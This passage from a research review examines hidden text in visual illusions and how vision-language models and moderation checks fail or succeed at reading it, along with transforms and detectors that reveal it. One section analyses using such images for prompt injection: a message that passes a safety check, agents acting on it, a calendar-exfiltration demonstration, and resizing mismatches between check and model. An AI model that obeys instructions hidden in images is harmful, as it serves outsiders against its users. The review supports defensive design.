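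The inequality limits the total loss but doesn't show which part of it is larger. Peng and colleagues ran their identity probes on Qwen3.5-9B before and after the layer that merges neighbouring patches into visual tokens. The score for Chinese characters fell from 0.707 to 0.700, and the score for Latin letters rose from 0.555 to 0.573. At least as measured by a simple probe, this layer removes almost no information about the hidden characters.

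Some information may also reach the language model without affecting its answer. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested this by asking models to count things in images where the true number differs from the familiar one. The study trained probes on every layer of the language model and examined cases where the model gave the familiar number. A probe at an intermediate layer gave the true number a probability above 50% in 49.8% of these cases for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and 62.5% for a 7-billion-parameter one. Later layers favoured the familiar number. *Responses Fall Short of Understanding* (2026) also reports a gap between probe results and model answers, for questions about documents. Neither study used hidden-content illusions, so they show only that such a gap can occur.

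Peng and colleagues found a related pattern in hidden text. They gave Qwen3.5-9B the correct beginning of a hidden string and looked at how it ranked the wrong characters that might come next. Over 120 positions, this ranking had a correlation of 0.555 with the model's ranking without the image, and 0.126 with a ranking by visual similarity to the correct character, where 1 means perfect agreement. The model's ranking depended more on what would be plausible as text than on the shapes in the picture.

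The main obstacle seems to be the vision encoder rather than the language model. When Peng and colleagues trained only the language model to read hidden text, the SquintBench score rose from 26.5 to just 29.3. When they trained only the vision encoder, it reached 71.1. If the original encoder had supplied the characters in a usable form, training the language model should have helped far more. Ordinary supervised training with the encoder frozen also left the score low, at 27.3.

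### Do the explanations conflict?

Qu and colleagues, who studied CLIP, conclude that the encoder overlooks the hidden message. Peng and colleagues, who studied Qwen3.5-9B's encoder, conclude that it detects hidden text but represents the characters weakly. CLIP learned to match images with captions, while Qwen3.5-9B is a 2026 model that reads ordinary text well, and its newer encoder could easily retain more of the message.

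They also asked different questions. Clusters and similarity scores show what dominates an embedding, while a probe can find a weak signal that has little effect on either. Both conclusions could be true of the same network, as the example with components of 10 and 1 shows. Qu and colleagues ran both kinds of test on CLIP, and their simple classifier found only a weak trace. But it had to separate hateful messages from harmless ones, whereas Peng and colleagues' probes had to detect text or identify a character. Neither group ran the same probe on both encoders, so we don't know how much of the disagreement comes from the networks and how much from the tests.

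The two accounts nearly agree about character identification. A score of 0.718 or 0.612 is poor for a probe that had labelled examples and only ten characters to distinguish. A model transcribing an image must choose among thousands of possible characters, usually with no hint that the image contains text. Training the encoder also helped much more than training the language model, so it is reasonable to attribute this part of the failure to the encoder.

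The accounts differ more on whether anything in the model indicates that text is present. Qwen3.5-9B's encoder seems to contain such a signal even though the model often reports no text, if the probe detected text and not just large-scale contrast. A moderation system could use the signal to send an image to a human reviewer even if it couldn't read the text.

High-frequency attention bias fits both accounts. If texture dominates attention inside the encoder, the resulting features could contain a trace of the message without recording its strokes clearly. Tu and colleagues didn't test this link directly, because they measured where attention falls but not what the features contain.

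### What remains unknown about closed models

Outside researchers can't inspect the features or attention weights of GPT, Claude or Gemini, so they can only change the input and observe the output. Tu and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro this way, covering random parts of an image and recording how the output changed. As they removed fine detail, the parts that most affected the answer shifted towards the characters. Accuracy also rose, as it did with Qwen3-VL-8B. This suggests that fine detail interferes with reading in Gemini too, but doesn't show whether the encoder or the language model is responsible.

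Shrinking the images affects the newer closed models differently. When Peng and colleagues replaced the SquintBench images with copies of 40 by 40 pixels, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 18.2 to 44.9, but Claude Opus 5's fell from 22.3 to 11.1 and GPT-6 Astra's from 8.3 to 6.3. If fine detail were the only obstacle, all three should have improved. The models may differ in their encoders, in how their software resizes small images, or in how readily they attempt an answer. In 750 of GPT-6 Astra's 974 failures on the small copies, its response was that it could not read or view the image, so its score may depend more on how readily it guesses than on its vision.

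The same uncertainty applies to the commercial moderation classifiers. Qu and colleagues could examine the encoders of the open systems but not those of Google, Microsoft or OpenAI. Several of these services also missed most of the hateful content when it wasn't hidden in an illusion, and difficulty recognizing coarse structure can't explain those misses. To find out where a closed system loses the message, its developer would have to probe its internal features or give outside researchers access to them.

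## Could a hidden message pass a safety check and still reach the model?

A model that can't read a hidden instruction can't follow it, so the weakness that hurts moderation also gives an AI assistant some protection. That protection would fail if the safety check missed a message that the assistant's model could read. The message could then act as a prompt injection, an instruction placed in material a model processes, such as a web page or photo, so that the model obeys it as if it came from the user.

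Three things have to happen for this to work, and the overall risk is the product of their probabilities:

P(success) = P(miss) × P(read | miss) × P(act | miss and read)

The vertical bar means "given that". The miss rate is the probability that the check passes the image. The reading rate is the probability that the model recovers the instruction from an image that passed the check, and the acting rate is the probability that the model then follows the instruction.

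Take some invented numbers. If the check misses 98% of such images, the model reads 5% of those and acts on half of what it reads, the product is

0.98 × 0.05 × 0.5 ≈ 2.5%

If a better model reads 85% and nothing else changes, it is

0.98 × 0.85 × 0.5 ≈ 42%

The risk is 17 times as high, even though the check is no worse than before. Even the lower risk, 2.5% per image, is only limited reassurance when someone can keep trying. If the attempts are independent, 28 different images give about an even chance of at least one success.

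The condition "given that the check missed it" matters because separate tests of the check and the model can't distinguish a safe system from an unsafe one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the check catches five illusions out of 100 and the model behind it can read five. If these are the same five, no readable instruction gets through. If the model reads five others, they are all among the 95 images that the check passed. The separate tests would give the same scores in both cases.

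A company could therefore reduce the risk by using equally capable models for both jobs. If the check in the second example also read 85% of the images, it would miss 15%. The product would be about 6% if the two models failed independently. But two copies of the same model would mostly fail on the same illusions, so the product would be close to zero. Some gap would remain because a model's answer can vary with the question and between runs.

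### How much is known about each rate

There is strong evidence that safety checks often miss hidden hateful content. Stable Diffusion's own safety checker blocked only 3.0% of the illusions that Qu and colleagues made. But a hate classifier would pass an instruction to an AI model such as "Reply in French" even in plain type, because it contains nothing hateful. A check for prompt injection would have to read the hidden words first, and most current models would fail to do so when given only the original image.

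The same weakness keeps the reading rate low. The hypothetical 5% is close to the rate Tu and colleagues measured when they tested models on realistic scenes, and many of those scenes hid a single character. An instruction would probably be harder to read because it needs several words, most of them legible and in the right order.

The invented 85% is also plausible. Peng and colleagues trained a small open model to read hidden text from the original image alone, and its ANLS score on their moderation images rose from 26.5 to 88.6. That score is not the probability of reading a hidden instruction, but the increase shows that a reading rate that is low today can rise quickly.

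Transcription tests don't measure how often a model acts on a hidden message. In these tests, the model only has to copy out text, so it can correctly report the word "OBEY" without obeying anything. Whether it would act on a hidden order depends on its training, the user's task and what the surrounding software allows it to do.

### Direct tests

In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested illusions that carried instructions. Commercial models mostly recovered the instructions only from severely shrunken copies of the images. Two web agents, programs that use a model to operate websites, acted on the instructions in about 4% of trials, against about 2% in the comparison condition.

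That difference could be due to chance, because with 300 trials per agent, the percentages correspond to only 23 actions in total against 12. The comparison condition may also have contained hidden instructions, since the agents reported noticing one in 13% and 37% of those trials. The study therefore doesn't clearly show how often the agents would have taken the same actions with an ordinary picture on the page.

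It does give a first idea of the acting rate. One agent reported noticing the hidden instruction in 68% of trials and acted on it in about 6% of those. The other reported noticing it in 30% and acted on it in about 12% of those. If the acting rate is 10% instead of the invented 50%, the two earlier products fall to about 0.5% and 8%. But the agents ran on GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash, neither of which is among the strongest current models, and a different website or set of permissions could change the result in either direction.

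### Why success rates for other images don't transfer

Reported success rates are much higher for other ways of attacking a model through an image. *VisInject* (Liu and Lao, 2026) reviews work that includes success rates of roughly 70% to 90% for attacks that use visible text, optimised perturbations or a combination of methods.

The main obstacle for a hidden-content illusion is getting the model to read the text. Current models read visible text well, so a high success rate for images that contain it mostly shows how often a model acts on text it has read. Perturbations don't need to be read, because they can change a model's output without containing any legible words.

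Many of these figures also measure jailbreaks rather than prompt injection. In a typical jailbreak test, the user sends the image to get forbidden content, and the attack succeeds if the model fails to refuse. In a prompt injection, an innocent user asks an ordinary question, and the attack succeeds only if the model abandons that task for one set by a stranger. A model that is poor at refusing could still ignore instructions it finds in a photo.

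An attack's success also depends on the target model. In *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) surveyed 50 papers, including ten on attacks that use diffusion models against vision-language models, and concluded that diffusion-based attacks still work less well on closed frontier models than on other models.

Deployed products can be attacked through images. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) reports that several assistants, including Google's, acted on text that appeared only after their software had shrunk an image. Unlike an illusion, that technique depends on the exact arithmetic of a particular resizing program and uses text that people can't see at full size. The two methods also differ in how clear the words are in the image the model receives, so success with one is weak evidence that the other would work.

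In one of those demonstrations, the assistant sent a user's calendar data to an outsider. The connected software approved every action without asking the user, so the assistant acted much more often than it would have if the user had to approve each action.

### Disturbing an answer and controlling it

An attack can also have a high success rate while giving the attacker little control over the model's answer. Liu and Lao added faint perturbations to photos and screenshots, asked four small open models harmless questions about them, and compared the answers with those for the clean images. They judged separately whether the answer had changed and whether it contained any part of a phrase chosen in advance.

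| Outcome | Share of 6,615 pairs of answers |
|---|---|
| The answer changed noticeably | 66.4% |
| It contained anything related to the chosen phrase | 0.756% (50 pairs) |
| It contained the phrase word for word, or nearly so | 0.030% (2 pairs) |

The models differed sharply, which the averages don't show. The answers from BLIP-2, one of the four, did not change in any of its 2,205 pairs. For the other three, more than 99% of answers changed, but only 1.1% contained anything related to the phrase. Most of the 50 hits were weak. For example, a description that mentioned the word "PRESIDENT" counted as a hit for a phrase about a stolen election.

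In neither of the two best hits did the model obey an instruction. In one, it reproduced the attacker's words by including a web address that wasn't there when it transcribed a screenshot of computer code. One of the seven phrases was an order to disregard earlier instructions, and nothing related to it appeared in any answer.

These results concern perturbations, so the percentages don't apply to illusions, but the distinction between disturbing a model's answer and commanding the model still does. An illusion could easily disturb an answer, since an odd arrangement of trees might lead the model to describe the scene differently. That would count as a success in a test that only measured whether the answer changed, but it wouldn't show whether a hidden message can command the model.

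A sound test would follow each image through the whole system and record three results: whether the check flagged it, whether the model could report the hidden words, and whether the model took the specific action requested in them. The action should be harmless and one the model would almost never take otherwise. Testing the same scene without a message would show how often the model takes the action anyway, and testing the same words in plain type would show how often it follows text it can certainly read.

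Counting the images that pass all three stages avoids the problem of multiplying averages from separate studies. The test also has to be large enough, because even if none of 300 images succeeded, the true rate could still be about 1%.

### When the check and the model receive different images

The safety check and the model may receive different pixels from the same upload. Software often resizes an image before a model receives it, and two parts of one system may resize it differently. The check could then miss a hidden message that the model reads, even if the check uses the same model.

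In *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026) show how large the effect can be, using harmless images. Their font draws one text in thin, sharp outlines and another in soft shading across the same letters. In one image, the outlines spell "SORRY ROBOT" and the shading spells "HAPPY HUMAN". They gave 300 such images to six recent models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, at 512 by 512 pixels and at 64 by 64. Ten people also read the images. The table shows the percentage of texts that each group read exactly.

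| Text and reader | 512 × 512 pixels | 64 × 64 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Outlined text, people | 99.7 | 0.0 |
| Outlined text, six models | 80.3–99.7 | 0.0 |
| Shaded text, people | 96.3 | 98.7 |
| Shaded text, six models | 0.0–1.0 | 93.7–100.0 |

At 512 pixels, the models read the outlines but almost never the shading, even when the prompt explained where to look. When a model did give a second text, it had usually made it up. At 64 pixels, the same models read the shading almost perfectly. A safety check that processes the image at 512 pixels and a model that processes it at 64 would therefore report different texts from the same file.

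The font is a much easier case than a scene built by a diffusion model, because its shading forms clean letters on a plain background. Shrinking the moderation images also didn't help every model. The font results therefore show how far apart two readings can be, but not how often illusions produce such a gap.

These services commonly process the same picture at different sizes. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, GPT-6 Astra receives a 2048 by 2048 pixel picture unchanged by default, at 1600 by 1600 on the "high" setting, and at no more than 512 by 512 on "low". The older GPT-5.4 receives the same picture at full size on "low". If a developer used one of these models for the safety check and the other to answer, with both set to "low", the two could receive copies that differ fourfold in width.

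This mismatch would not necessarily expose the system to attack. Zhao and colleagues made hidden instructions legible by shrinking images far more than any reduction in OpenAI's table, and the effect nearly disappeared when they shrank the images less. If the check receives the smaller copy, it may also detect coarse text better than the model does, in which case the mismatch helps the defence.

### What this means for the design of a system

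The safety check should receive every version of the image that the model receives, including the original, any resized copy and any crop. If an agent works from screenshots, the check should also receive the picture as it appears in the screenshot. If the model can run tools that enlarge or blur an image, the check should receive their output too. As Chen and Soydaner point out, even a well-aligned model can't judge an image safely without access to the relevant visual evidence.

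Zhao and colleagues tested a check of this kind, called ScaleGuard. A model transcribes the image at full size and in nine smaller versions, and ScaleGuard rejects the image if text appears consistently in the smaller versions but not in the full-size one. Without ScaleGuard, the model read the hidden text only in the shrunken copy for 61.4% of 70 test images. With ScaleGuard, that share fell to 24.3%, counting only images that passed the check. On a separate set, made after the attacker had adapted to ScaleGuard once, it fell from 42.5% to 15.0%.

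ScaleGuard rejected none of the 70 harmless images in the main test. This is encouraging, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 5%. ScaleGuard also needs ten transcriptions per upload. Measures that need less computation, such as mild blurring or compression, made no measurable difference, probably because they leave the coarse structure intact.

Since no check will catch every hidden message, the system should also rarely act on those that get through. It should treat text from an image as data, which the model may report or summarize, and never as a command. The model can't guarantee this by itself. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains that current language models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt.

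Developers can train a model to respect such a boundary most of the time. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command in which every instruction has an authority level, so that the model can settle conflicts between OpenAI, the developer and the user. The person who put the words into a photo may be none of these, and the model can still misjudge where an instruction came from or apply the ranking incorrectly.

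Limits in the software around the model are firmer. Trail of Bits recommends showing users the exact image the model receives and requiring explicit confirmation before text in an image can trigger a sensitive action. If the image is an illusion, a preview of a shrunken copy might even make the hidden word easier to spot. If a landscape photo contained a hidden order to delete a calendar, the assistant could still report the words to the user, but the calendar software would delete nothing until the user agreed.

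## Does changing the view reveal the hidden message?

It often does. If software blurs or shrinks an image before a model receives it, the model can go from almost never reading the hidden message to usually reading it. But the amount of blurring or shrinking that reveals one message can erase another of a different size.

### What each transform does

A Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. The weights follow a bell curve:

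w(x, y) ∝ e^(−(x² + y²) / 2σ²)

Here x and y are the horizontal and vertical distances from the central pixel, and σ sets the width of the blur. Shrinking an image also averages neighbouring pixels, but the result has fewer pixels.

In the earlier example, averaging blocks of pixels reduced the texture from 40 brightness levels to 5, while the letter stayed 20 levels lighter than its background. This made the letter stand out but left the picture grey and flat.

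Histogram equalisation spreads the brightness values over the full range. Each pixel gets the level

new level = 255 × (share of pixels no brighter than this one)

A detailed photo usually fills most of the brightness range already, so equalisation changes it little. Blurring narrows the range, so equalisation has more effect afterwards. If it stretches the blurred example sixfold, the letter becomes 120 levels lighter than its background and the texture has a standard deviation of 30. The letter stands out by four standard deviations, as it did before, so equalisation has added no information, though it may help a model that responds weakly to faint differences.

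Edge detection marks the places where brightness changes sharply. A common measure is the gradient magnitude,

|∇I| = √(Iₓ² + Iᵧ²)

where Iₓ and Iᵧ are the changes in brightness across and down the picture. Before averaging, neighbouring pixels in the example typically differ by 40 × √2 ≈ 57 levels because of the texture alone, and the border of the letter adds a step of only 20. An edge detector would mostly outline texture. After averaging, neighbouring blocks differ by about 7 levels, and the letter's outline becomes visible.

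Separating figure from ground means deciding which pixels belong to the message. The simplest way is to pick a brightness threshold and turn every pixel above it white and every pixel below it black. In the example, this works far better on the averaged blocks than on the original pixels. A single threshold for the whole picture fails when the lighting varies, because a letter can be darker than the sky at the top and lighter than the forest at the bottom.

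### Blur and contrast on hateful illusions

Qu and colleagues tested their hateful illusions with all these kinds of transform except figure-ground separation. They also converted images to greyscale, adjusted the brightness curve, and repeated each picture in a grid of small copies. A Gaussian blur followed by histogram equalisation worked best. It raised the share of hateful images that GPT-4o flagged from 3% to 70%, and the share that Q16 flagged from 21% to 82%.

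The result for GPT-4o is easier to believe than the one for Q16. After the transform, Q16 flagged the illusions slightly more often than it had flagged the messages as plain control images (about 79%, weighted by the number of illusions of each type). Some of the extra flags may be a reaction to dark, blurry, high-contrast pictures in general.

A test on harmless illusions would settle this, but Qu and colleagues report only the share of hateful images flagged after the transforms. Q16 had flagged 17% of the harmless digit illusions in their original form. If that rate stayed the same, its balanced accuracy would be

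(82 + 83) / 2 = 82.5%

If the transform raised the false alarms to 60%, balanced accuracy would be only 61%.

Tu and colleagues later applied the same transform to hateful illusions and tested a newer model, Qwen3-VL-8B. Its accuracy rose from 4.3% to 63.5%, so the benefit extends beyond the models in the original test.

### Shrinking the image

SemVink, the method Li and colleagues propose, shrinks the image to between 32 and 128 pixels on a side, keeping its proportions, and gives the model only the small copy. With these copies, the 11 models they tested on HC-Bench identified 91% to 100% of the hidden objects and scored similarly on hidden text. As discussed earlier, hints that named the answer may have inflated these scores.

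Li and colleagues chose the size range from tests on one image that hid the words "New York". All five models in that test read it at 32 to 128 pixels, and none did at larger sizes. Three could also read it below 32 pixels. The best range for other messages could be quite different. In a copy 32 pixels wide, each character of an eight-character string gets at most 4 pixels of width, which is barely enough for a Latin letter and far too little for a Chinese character with a dozen strokes.

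They also tried to imitate squinting by darkening the same image and raising its contrast. None of the three settings helped any of the five models. Combining edge detection, colour segmentation and histogram equalisation helped only Qwen2-VL-7B. This is consistent with the success of equalisation on the hateful illusions, where blurring had already removed most of the texture.

### Asking the model to look harder

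Telling models to change the image helps much less than changing it for them. Li and colleagues told the models to adjust the contrast and zoom in or out, and in a separate test gave them worked examples that each included an original image, a processed copy and the answer. In both tests, the models did hardly any better than when asked directly.

The prompts described earlier helped just as little. Accuracy on the realistic scenes rose by at most 1.7 percentage points when Tu and colleagues asked models to imagine squinting, and Qu and colleagues' step-by-step prompt mostly lowered the scores.

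A prompt can't remove texture from the pixels, and most vision encoders compute their features without using the prompt. A model would need image-editing software to actually follow an instruction to change the view.

### Several strengths at once

SMSP, short for Strategy of Multi-Scale Perception, avoids having to guess the size of the message. Tu and colleagues designed it to imitate a person who squints, steps back and tries again:

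1. The software splits the image into waves with a Fourier transform, deletes every wave above a cutoff frequency, and turns the rest back into a picture.
2. It shrinks this picture and pastes it in the middle of a white canvas as large as the original.
3. It repeats both steps at three strengths.
4. The model receives the original and the three processed copies together, with a note that they are views of the same image.

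For a picture 1,000 pixels wide, the strongest version keeps waves of up to 6 cycles per image and shrinks the picture to 100 pixels. The middle version uses 12 cycles and 200 pixels, and the mildest uses 25 cycles and 400 pixels.

A capital E shows why all three versions are useful. Its three bars and two gaps make about 2.5 cycles from top to bottom. If the letter is 600 pixels tall, that is about 4 cycles per image, which is low enough to survive every cutoff. If it is 150 pixels tall, that is about 17 cycles per image, and only the mildest version keeps the bars apart. The strongest version is still needed for the large letter because it removes the most texture and shrinks the letter to 60 pixels. Models read compact characters better than ones spread across the whole picture, as the earlier results on patterned backgrounds showed.

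SMSP raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy across all IlluChar illusions from 13.0% to 84.0%. The next table breaks this down by the size of the hidden characters. Its first row averages the results for scenes and patterned backgrounds, weighted by the number of images.

| Input to Qwen3-VL-8B | Large | Medium | Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | 1.3% | 10.0% | 44.6% |
| Original and strongest version | 76.1% | 65.4% | 47.0% |
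| Original and middle version | 54.3% | 90.5% | 74.7% |
| Original and mildest version | 15.1% | 87.2% | 88.0% |
| Original and all three | 77.2% | 92.1% | 92.0% |

The strongest version accounts for nearly all the improvement on large characters, and the mildest for nearly all the improvement on small ones. Removing the filter reduced accuracy on large characters from 77.2% to 31.8%, and removing the shrinking step reduced it to 42.8%. Accuracy on small characters depended much less on either step.

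All six models improved, though by different amounts. These are the results for characters in realistic scenes:

| Model | Original, all sizes | SMSP, large | SMSP, medium | SMSP, small | SMSP, all sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 4.4% | 78.2% | 89.7% | 94.7% | 82.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.8% | 74.0% | 83.7% | 82.7% | 77.2% |
| GLM-4.5V | 4.9% | 58.5% | 92.9% | 88.0% | 69.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.2% | 45.8% | 78.0% | 76.0% | 56.6% |
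| GPT-5.2 | 3.3% | 38.4% | 72.3% | 77.3% | 50.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5% | 32.2% | 61.0% | 60.0% | 41.9% |

Large characters remain the hardest to read. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 read only about three quarters of the large set even in plain black on white, which explains part, but not all, of their lower scores.

Tu and colleagues also compared SMSP with nine other preprocessing and prompting methods on Qwen3-VL-8B. The best of these, which gave the model several resolutions of the image, reached 32.2% on the scenes, against 77.2% for SMSP. The researchers had tuned SMSP's settings on examples with the largest and smallest characters, and it is unclear whether they tuned the competing methods similarly.

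On hateful illusions, SMSP did only slightly better than simpler methods. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 71.0% with SMSP, 66.8% with a series of blurs followed by sharpening, and 63.5% with blur and equalisation. These messages probably vary less in size than IlluChar's, so one well-chosen setting works almost as well as three. GPT-5.2 scored only 27.0% on these images with SMSP.

### One setting erases what another reveals

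Blur and equalisation can also obscure text that is already legible. When Tu and colleagues applied them to plain black characters on white, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on small characters fell from 97.1% to 10.0%. Four of the other five models scored between 0.7% and 21.4%. Gemini 2.5 Pro is listed at 97.9%, but all three of its small-character scores for this transform match its scores for the squinting prompt, so they may be a copying error.

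The blurring and sharpening method has a similar weakness. It raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on the realistic scenes from 3.8% to 44.8%, but cut it from 48.7% to 17.1% on small characters in patterned backgrounds.

On SquintBench, Peng and colleagues replaced each moderation image with one of two reduced views. The scores are ANLS:

| Model | Original | One eighth of the width and height | 40 × 40 pixels |
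|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 26.50 | 38.22 | 68.60 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 24.44 | 34.37 | 66.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.15 | 27.90 | 44.91 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.26 | 22.41 | 11.07 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.33 | 8.13 | 6.26 |

The one-eighth copy is the larger of the two. A typical image in the collection is about 640 pixels wide, judging by the number of visual tokens Qwen3.5-9B uses for it, so its one-eighth copy is about 80 pixels wide. For the two Qwen models and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the smaller copy worked much better. For Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, the one-eighth copy made almost no difference.

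An average can stay the same when gains and losses cancel out. For example, a small copy may reveal a hidden web address but make a visible caption next to it illegible. Results for Qwen3.5-9B support this explanation, since it scored 38.22 with the one-eighth copy alone but 58.96 with the original and the copy together.

Despite the two low rows, reduced views can help these models. On the short strings from *Illusory VQA*, low-pass filtering cut GPT-6 Astra's word error rate from 119.60 to 65.27 and Claude Opus 5's from 166.50 to 83.53. On AdvOCR, GPT-6 Astra read 11.1% of the originals, none of the one-eighth copies and 44.4% of the 40-pixel copies. These percentages are consistent with a set of only 27 images, so they are imprecise, but an increase from 0 to 12 images read is large.

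The best size for one collection can also be wrong for another. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better with the 40-pixel copies on SquintBench, but on HC-Bench it read 33.9% of the texts from the one-eighth copies and 19.6% from the 40-pixel ones. A platform that tuned a single size on past images could miss hidden content in new ones.

### Side effects on ordinary images

Replacing every uploaded image with a blurred copy would make a general assistant far less accurate on ordinary image questions. When Tu and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-8B only SMSP's processed copies, its accuracy on SimpleVQA, a set of factual questions about images, fell from 47.5% to 5.0%. When they also included the original image, accuracy was 46.5%, and results on two other sets of ordinary image questions stayed within 3 points of the baseline.

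Adding a second view may hurt ordinary performance even when the original is included. When Peng and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-9B a one-eighth copy along with the original, accuracy on AI2D, a test about science diagrams, fell from 86.66% to 52.36%, although performance on documents hardly changed. Tu and colleagues, however, conclude that including the original is enough to protect ordinary performance. The disagreement may be due to the prompts, since SMSP's prompt for illusions explains how the images are related, whereas Peng and colleagues added the second view without changing the prompt. But the models and test questions also differed.

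A service can avoid this problem by checking all the views in a separate moderation request and having the assistant answer the user's question from the original image.

### False alarms and computing cost

SMSP's 84.0% doesn't measure how well it would work as a detector. Every illusion in IlluChar hides something, and the prompt told the model what kind of content to look for. A moderation system would mostly receive pictures that hide nothing, and a model that expects a word may report one where there is none. Tu and colleagues did not measure how often this happens.

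Checking several views separately can multiply false alarms. Suppose each view of a harmless image has a 2% chance of triggering one, independently of the others, and the system blocks the image if any view does. With four views, the chance is

1 − 0.98⁴ ≈ 7.8%

A million harmless uploads would then produce 78,000 false alarms instead of 20,000. In practice the views resemble each other, so their errors would overlap and the total would be lower. Requiring views to agree would reduce it further, but would let through any message legible in only one view.

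*Seeing beyond the pixels*, from the technology consultancy Thoughtworks, includes harmless images in its evaluation. Thoughtworks built Illusion-Guard, a system that first identifies how an image hides its text and then applies one matching transform. If the text is in the coarse structure, the system shrinks the image, blurs it and stretches the contrast. A multimodal model then describes the strokes it can make out before it outputs a reading.

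Thoughtworks reports that its Illusion-Guard system correctly classified 92.1% of images with this kind of text as safe or unsafe, and averaged 89.7% across six ways of hiding text. The article also gives an overall figure of 91.46% without explaining why it differs from the average. These figures don't show how many of the errors were false alarms. At 92.1% accuracy, if half of the images were harmless and every error was a false alarm, the system would have flagged about 16% of the harmless ones. Thoughtworks also warns that its hand-made transforms may fail on types of illusion they were not designed for.

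The amount of extra computation depends on how the system presents the added views. Tu and colleagues report that SMSP raised the input for Qwen3-VL-8B from 1,023 to 2,949 tokens and the time per image from 1.08 to 1.43 seconds. But 2,949 tokens corresponds to three images, and SMSP uses four, so the figures they list for one more view, 3,912 tokens and 1.77 seconds, may be closer to what SMSP requires.

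Most of SMSP's extra tokens represent blank canvas. In Peng and colleagues' setup, a small copy without the canvas took 64 visual tokens, compared with a median of 400 for an original. Tu and colleagues removed the shrinking and the canvas together when they tested SMSP's components, so we can't tell from their results whether the canvas helps enough to justify its extra tokens. Chen and Soydaner train a system to choose the most useful views for each image, which is another way to save computation.

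## Can a detector or a model be trained to see the hidden layer?

Detectors and models can be trained to see the hidden layer, at least in illusions that resemble the training data. The best detectors catch more than nine in ten hateful illusions in a test set, and after training, one open model can read most hidden text from the original image alone. It is much less clear how well these systems would work on a platform where almost every upload is harmless.

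### Retraining CLIP

Qu and colleagues used about 3,000 illusions to train and test their detectors. Half were hateful, and the other half hid digits, objects such as an apple or a chair, or the names of those objects. They trained on 80% of the images and tested on the remaining 600 or so.

The researchers compared two ways of turning CLIP into a detector. Linear probing trains a linear classifier on CLIP's image embedding. CLIP can also sort images by comparing each one with two phrases, such as "a hateful picture" and "a harmless picture". Prompt learning replaces these phrases with two vectors and adjusts them to separate the two groups of images as well as possible. The researchers tried each method with CLIP frozen and with all of its parameters trainable.

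| Method | CLIP | Accuracy | Hateful images caught | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | Frozen | 62.2% | 58.3% | 63.2% |
| Prompt learning | Frozen | 63.7% | 41.7% | 74.4% |
| Linear probing | Retrained | 82.3% | 84.7% | 80.9% |
| Prompt learning | Retrained | 93.8% | 94.7% | 93.1% |

Retraining CLIP helped far more than switching methods. Because the two groups were about equal in size, the last row also gives the false-alarm rate. If 93.1% of the flags were correct, the detector wrongly flagged

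0.947 × (1/0.931 − 1) ≈ 7%

of the harmless illusions.

The 93.8% result may not hold for a slur that was missing from the training data. Qu and colleagues do not report keeping messages or scenes separate between the training and test sets. Each message appears in about 25 legible illusions, so a random split would put nearly every message and every scene in both sets. A classifier could then do well by memorising the shapes of the 62 hateful messages. Qu and colleagues also warn that a dataset of this size could lead to overfitting.

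### A library of known messages

Adaptive View Retrieval, which Chen and Soydaner introduced in July 2026, identifies the hidden message by comparing the image with a library of templates, each a plain picture of one known message. It separately classifies the image as harmful or not.

The system makes seven views of every image:

- the original
- a slightly blurred copy with stronger contrast
- a map of the edges, with nearby strokes joined up
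- a black-and-white mask that separates figure from ground at an automatically chosen brightness threshold
- the same mask with black and white swapped
- the figure in its original colours on a plain background
- a heavily smoothed grey copy that keeps only coarse structure.

It makes the same seven views of every template, so it always compares like with like. A frozen CLIP encoder computes features for each view, and a small trained network turns them into an embedding of length one. Another small network, the gate, reads the features of all seven views and gives each view a weight. The score for template j is

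Sⱼ(x) = τ Σₖ αₖ(x) [zₖ(x) · zₖ(mⱼ)]

where zₖ(x) is the embedding of view k of the image, zₖ(mⱼ) is the embedding of the same view of template j, αₖ(x) is the gate's weight for that view, and τ is a scaling factor that the system learns. The weights add up to one. The product in brackets is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, and the template with the highest score wins.

An invented example with two views shows how the gate can change which template wins. Suppose the original view matches template A with a similarity of 0.1 and template B with 0.5, while the smoothed view matches A with 0.7 and B with 0.4. With equal weights, A scores 0.40 and B scores 0.45, so B wins. If the gate gives the smoothed view a weight of 0.8, A scores 0.58 and B scores 0.42, so A wins.

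To decide whether the image is harmful, a further network reads the weighted mixture of the image's own embeddings,

z̄(x) = Σₖ αₖ(x) zₖ(x)

and outputs a score. It does not use the template that the system has found. That limits the usefulness of the library. Chen and Soydaner point out that a platform can add new slurs and symbols as templates without retraining, but a new template changes only the name the system gives to a message. For the new entry to trigger a flag, the platform would have to act on the match itself.

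Training adjusts the small networks and τ to minimise

L = L_match + 0.5 L_harm + 0.01 L_gate

The first term penalises wrong matches, the second penalises wrong decisions about harm, and the third discourages the gate from putting all its weight on one view. Training with the matching term alone gave a balanced accuracy of 47.8% on the harm decision, no better than guessing, because that term doesn't teach the system what counts as harmful.

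### How far the 93.2% reaches

On the illusions that Qu and colleagues made, the full system reached a balanced accuracy of 93.2%, averaged over three training runs with a standard deviation of 3.1 points. Chen and Soydaner compared it with simpler versions:

| Version | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fixed filters, no training | At most about 60% |
| Trained on the original view only | 79.5% |
| Seven views, all weight on the original | 82.6% |
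| Seven views, equal weights | 89.1% |
| Seven views, weights from the gate | 93.2% |

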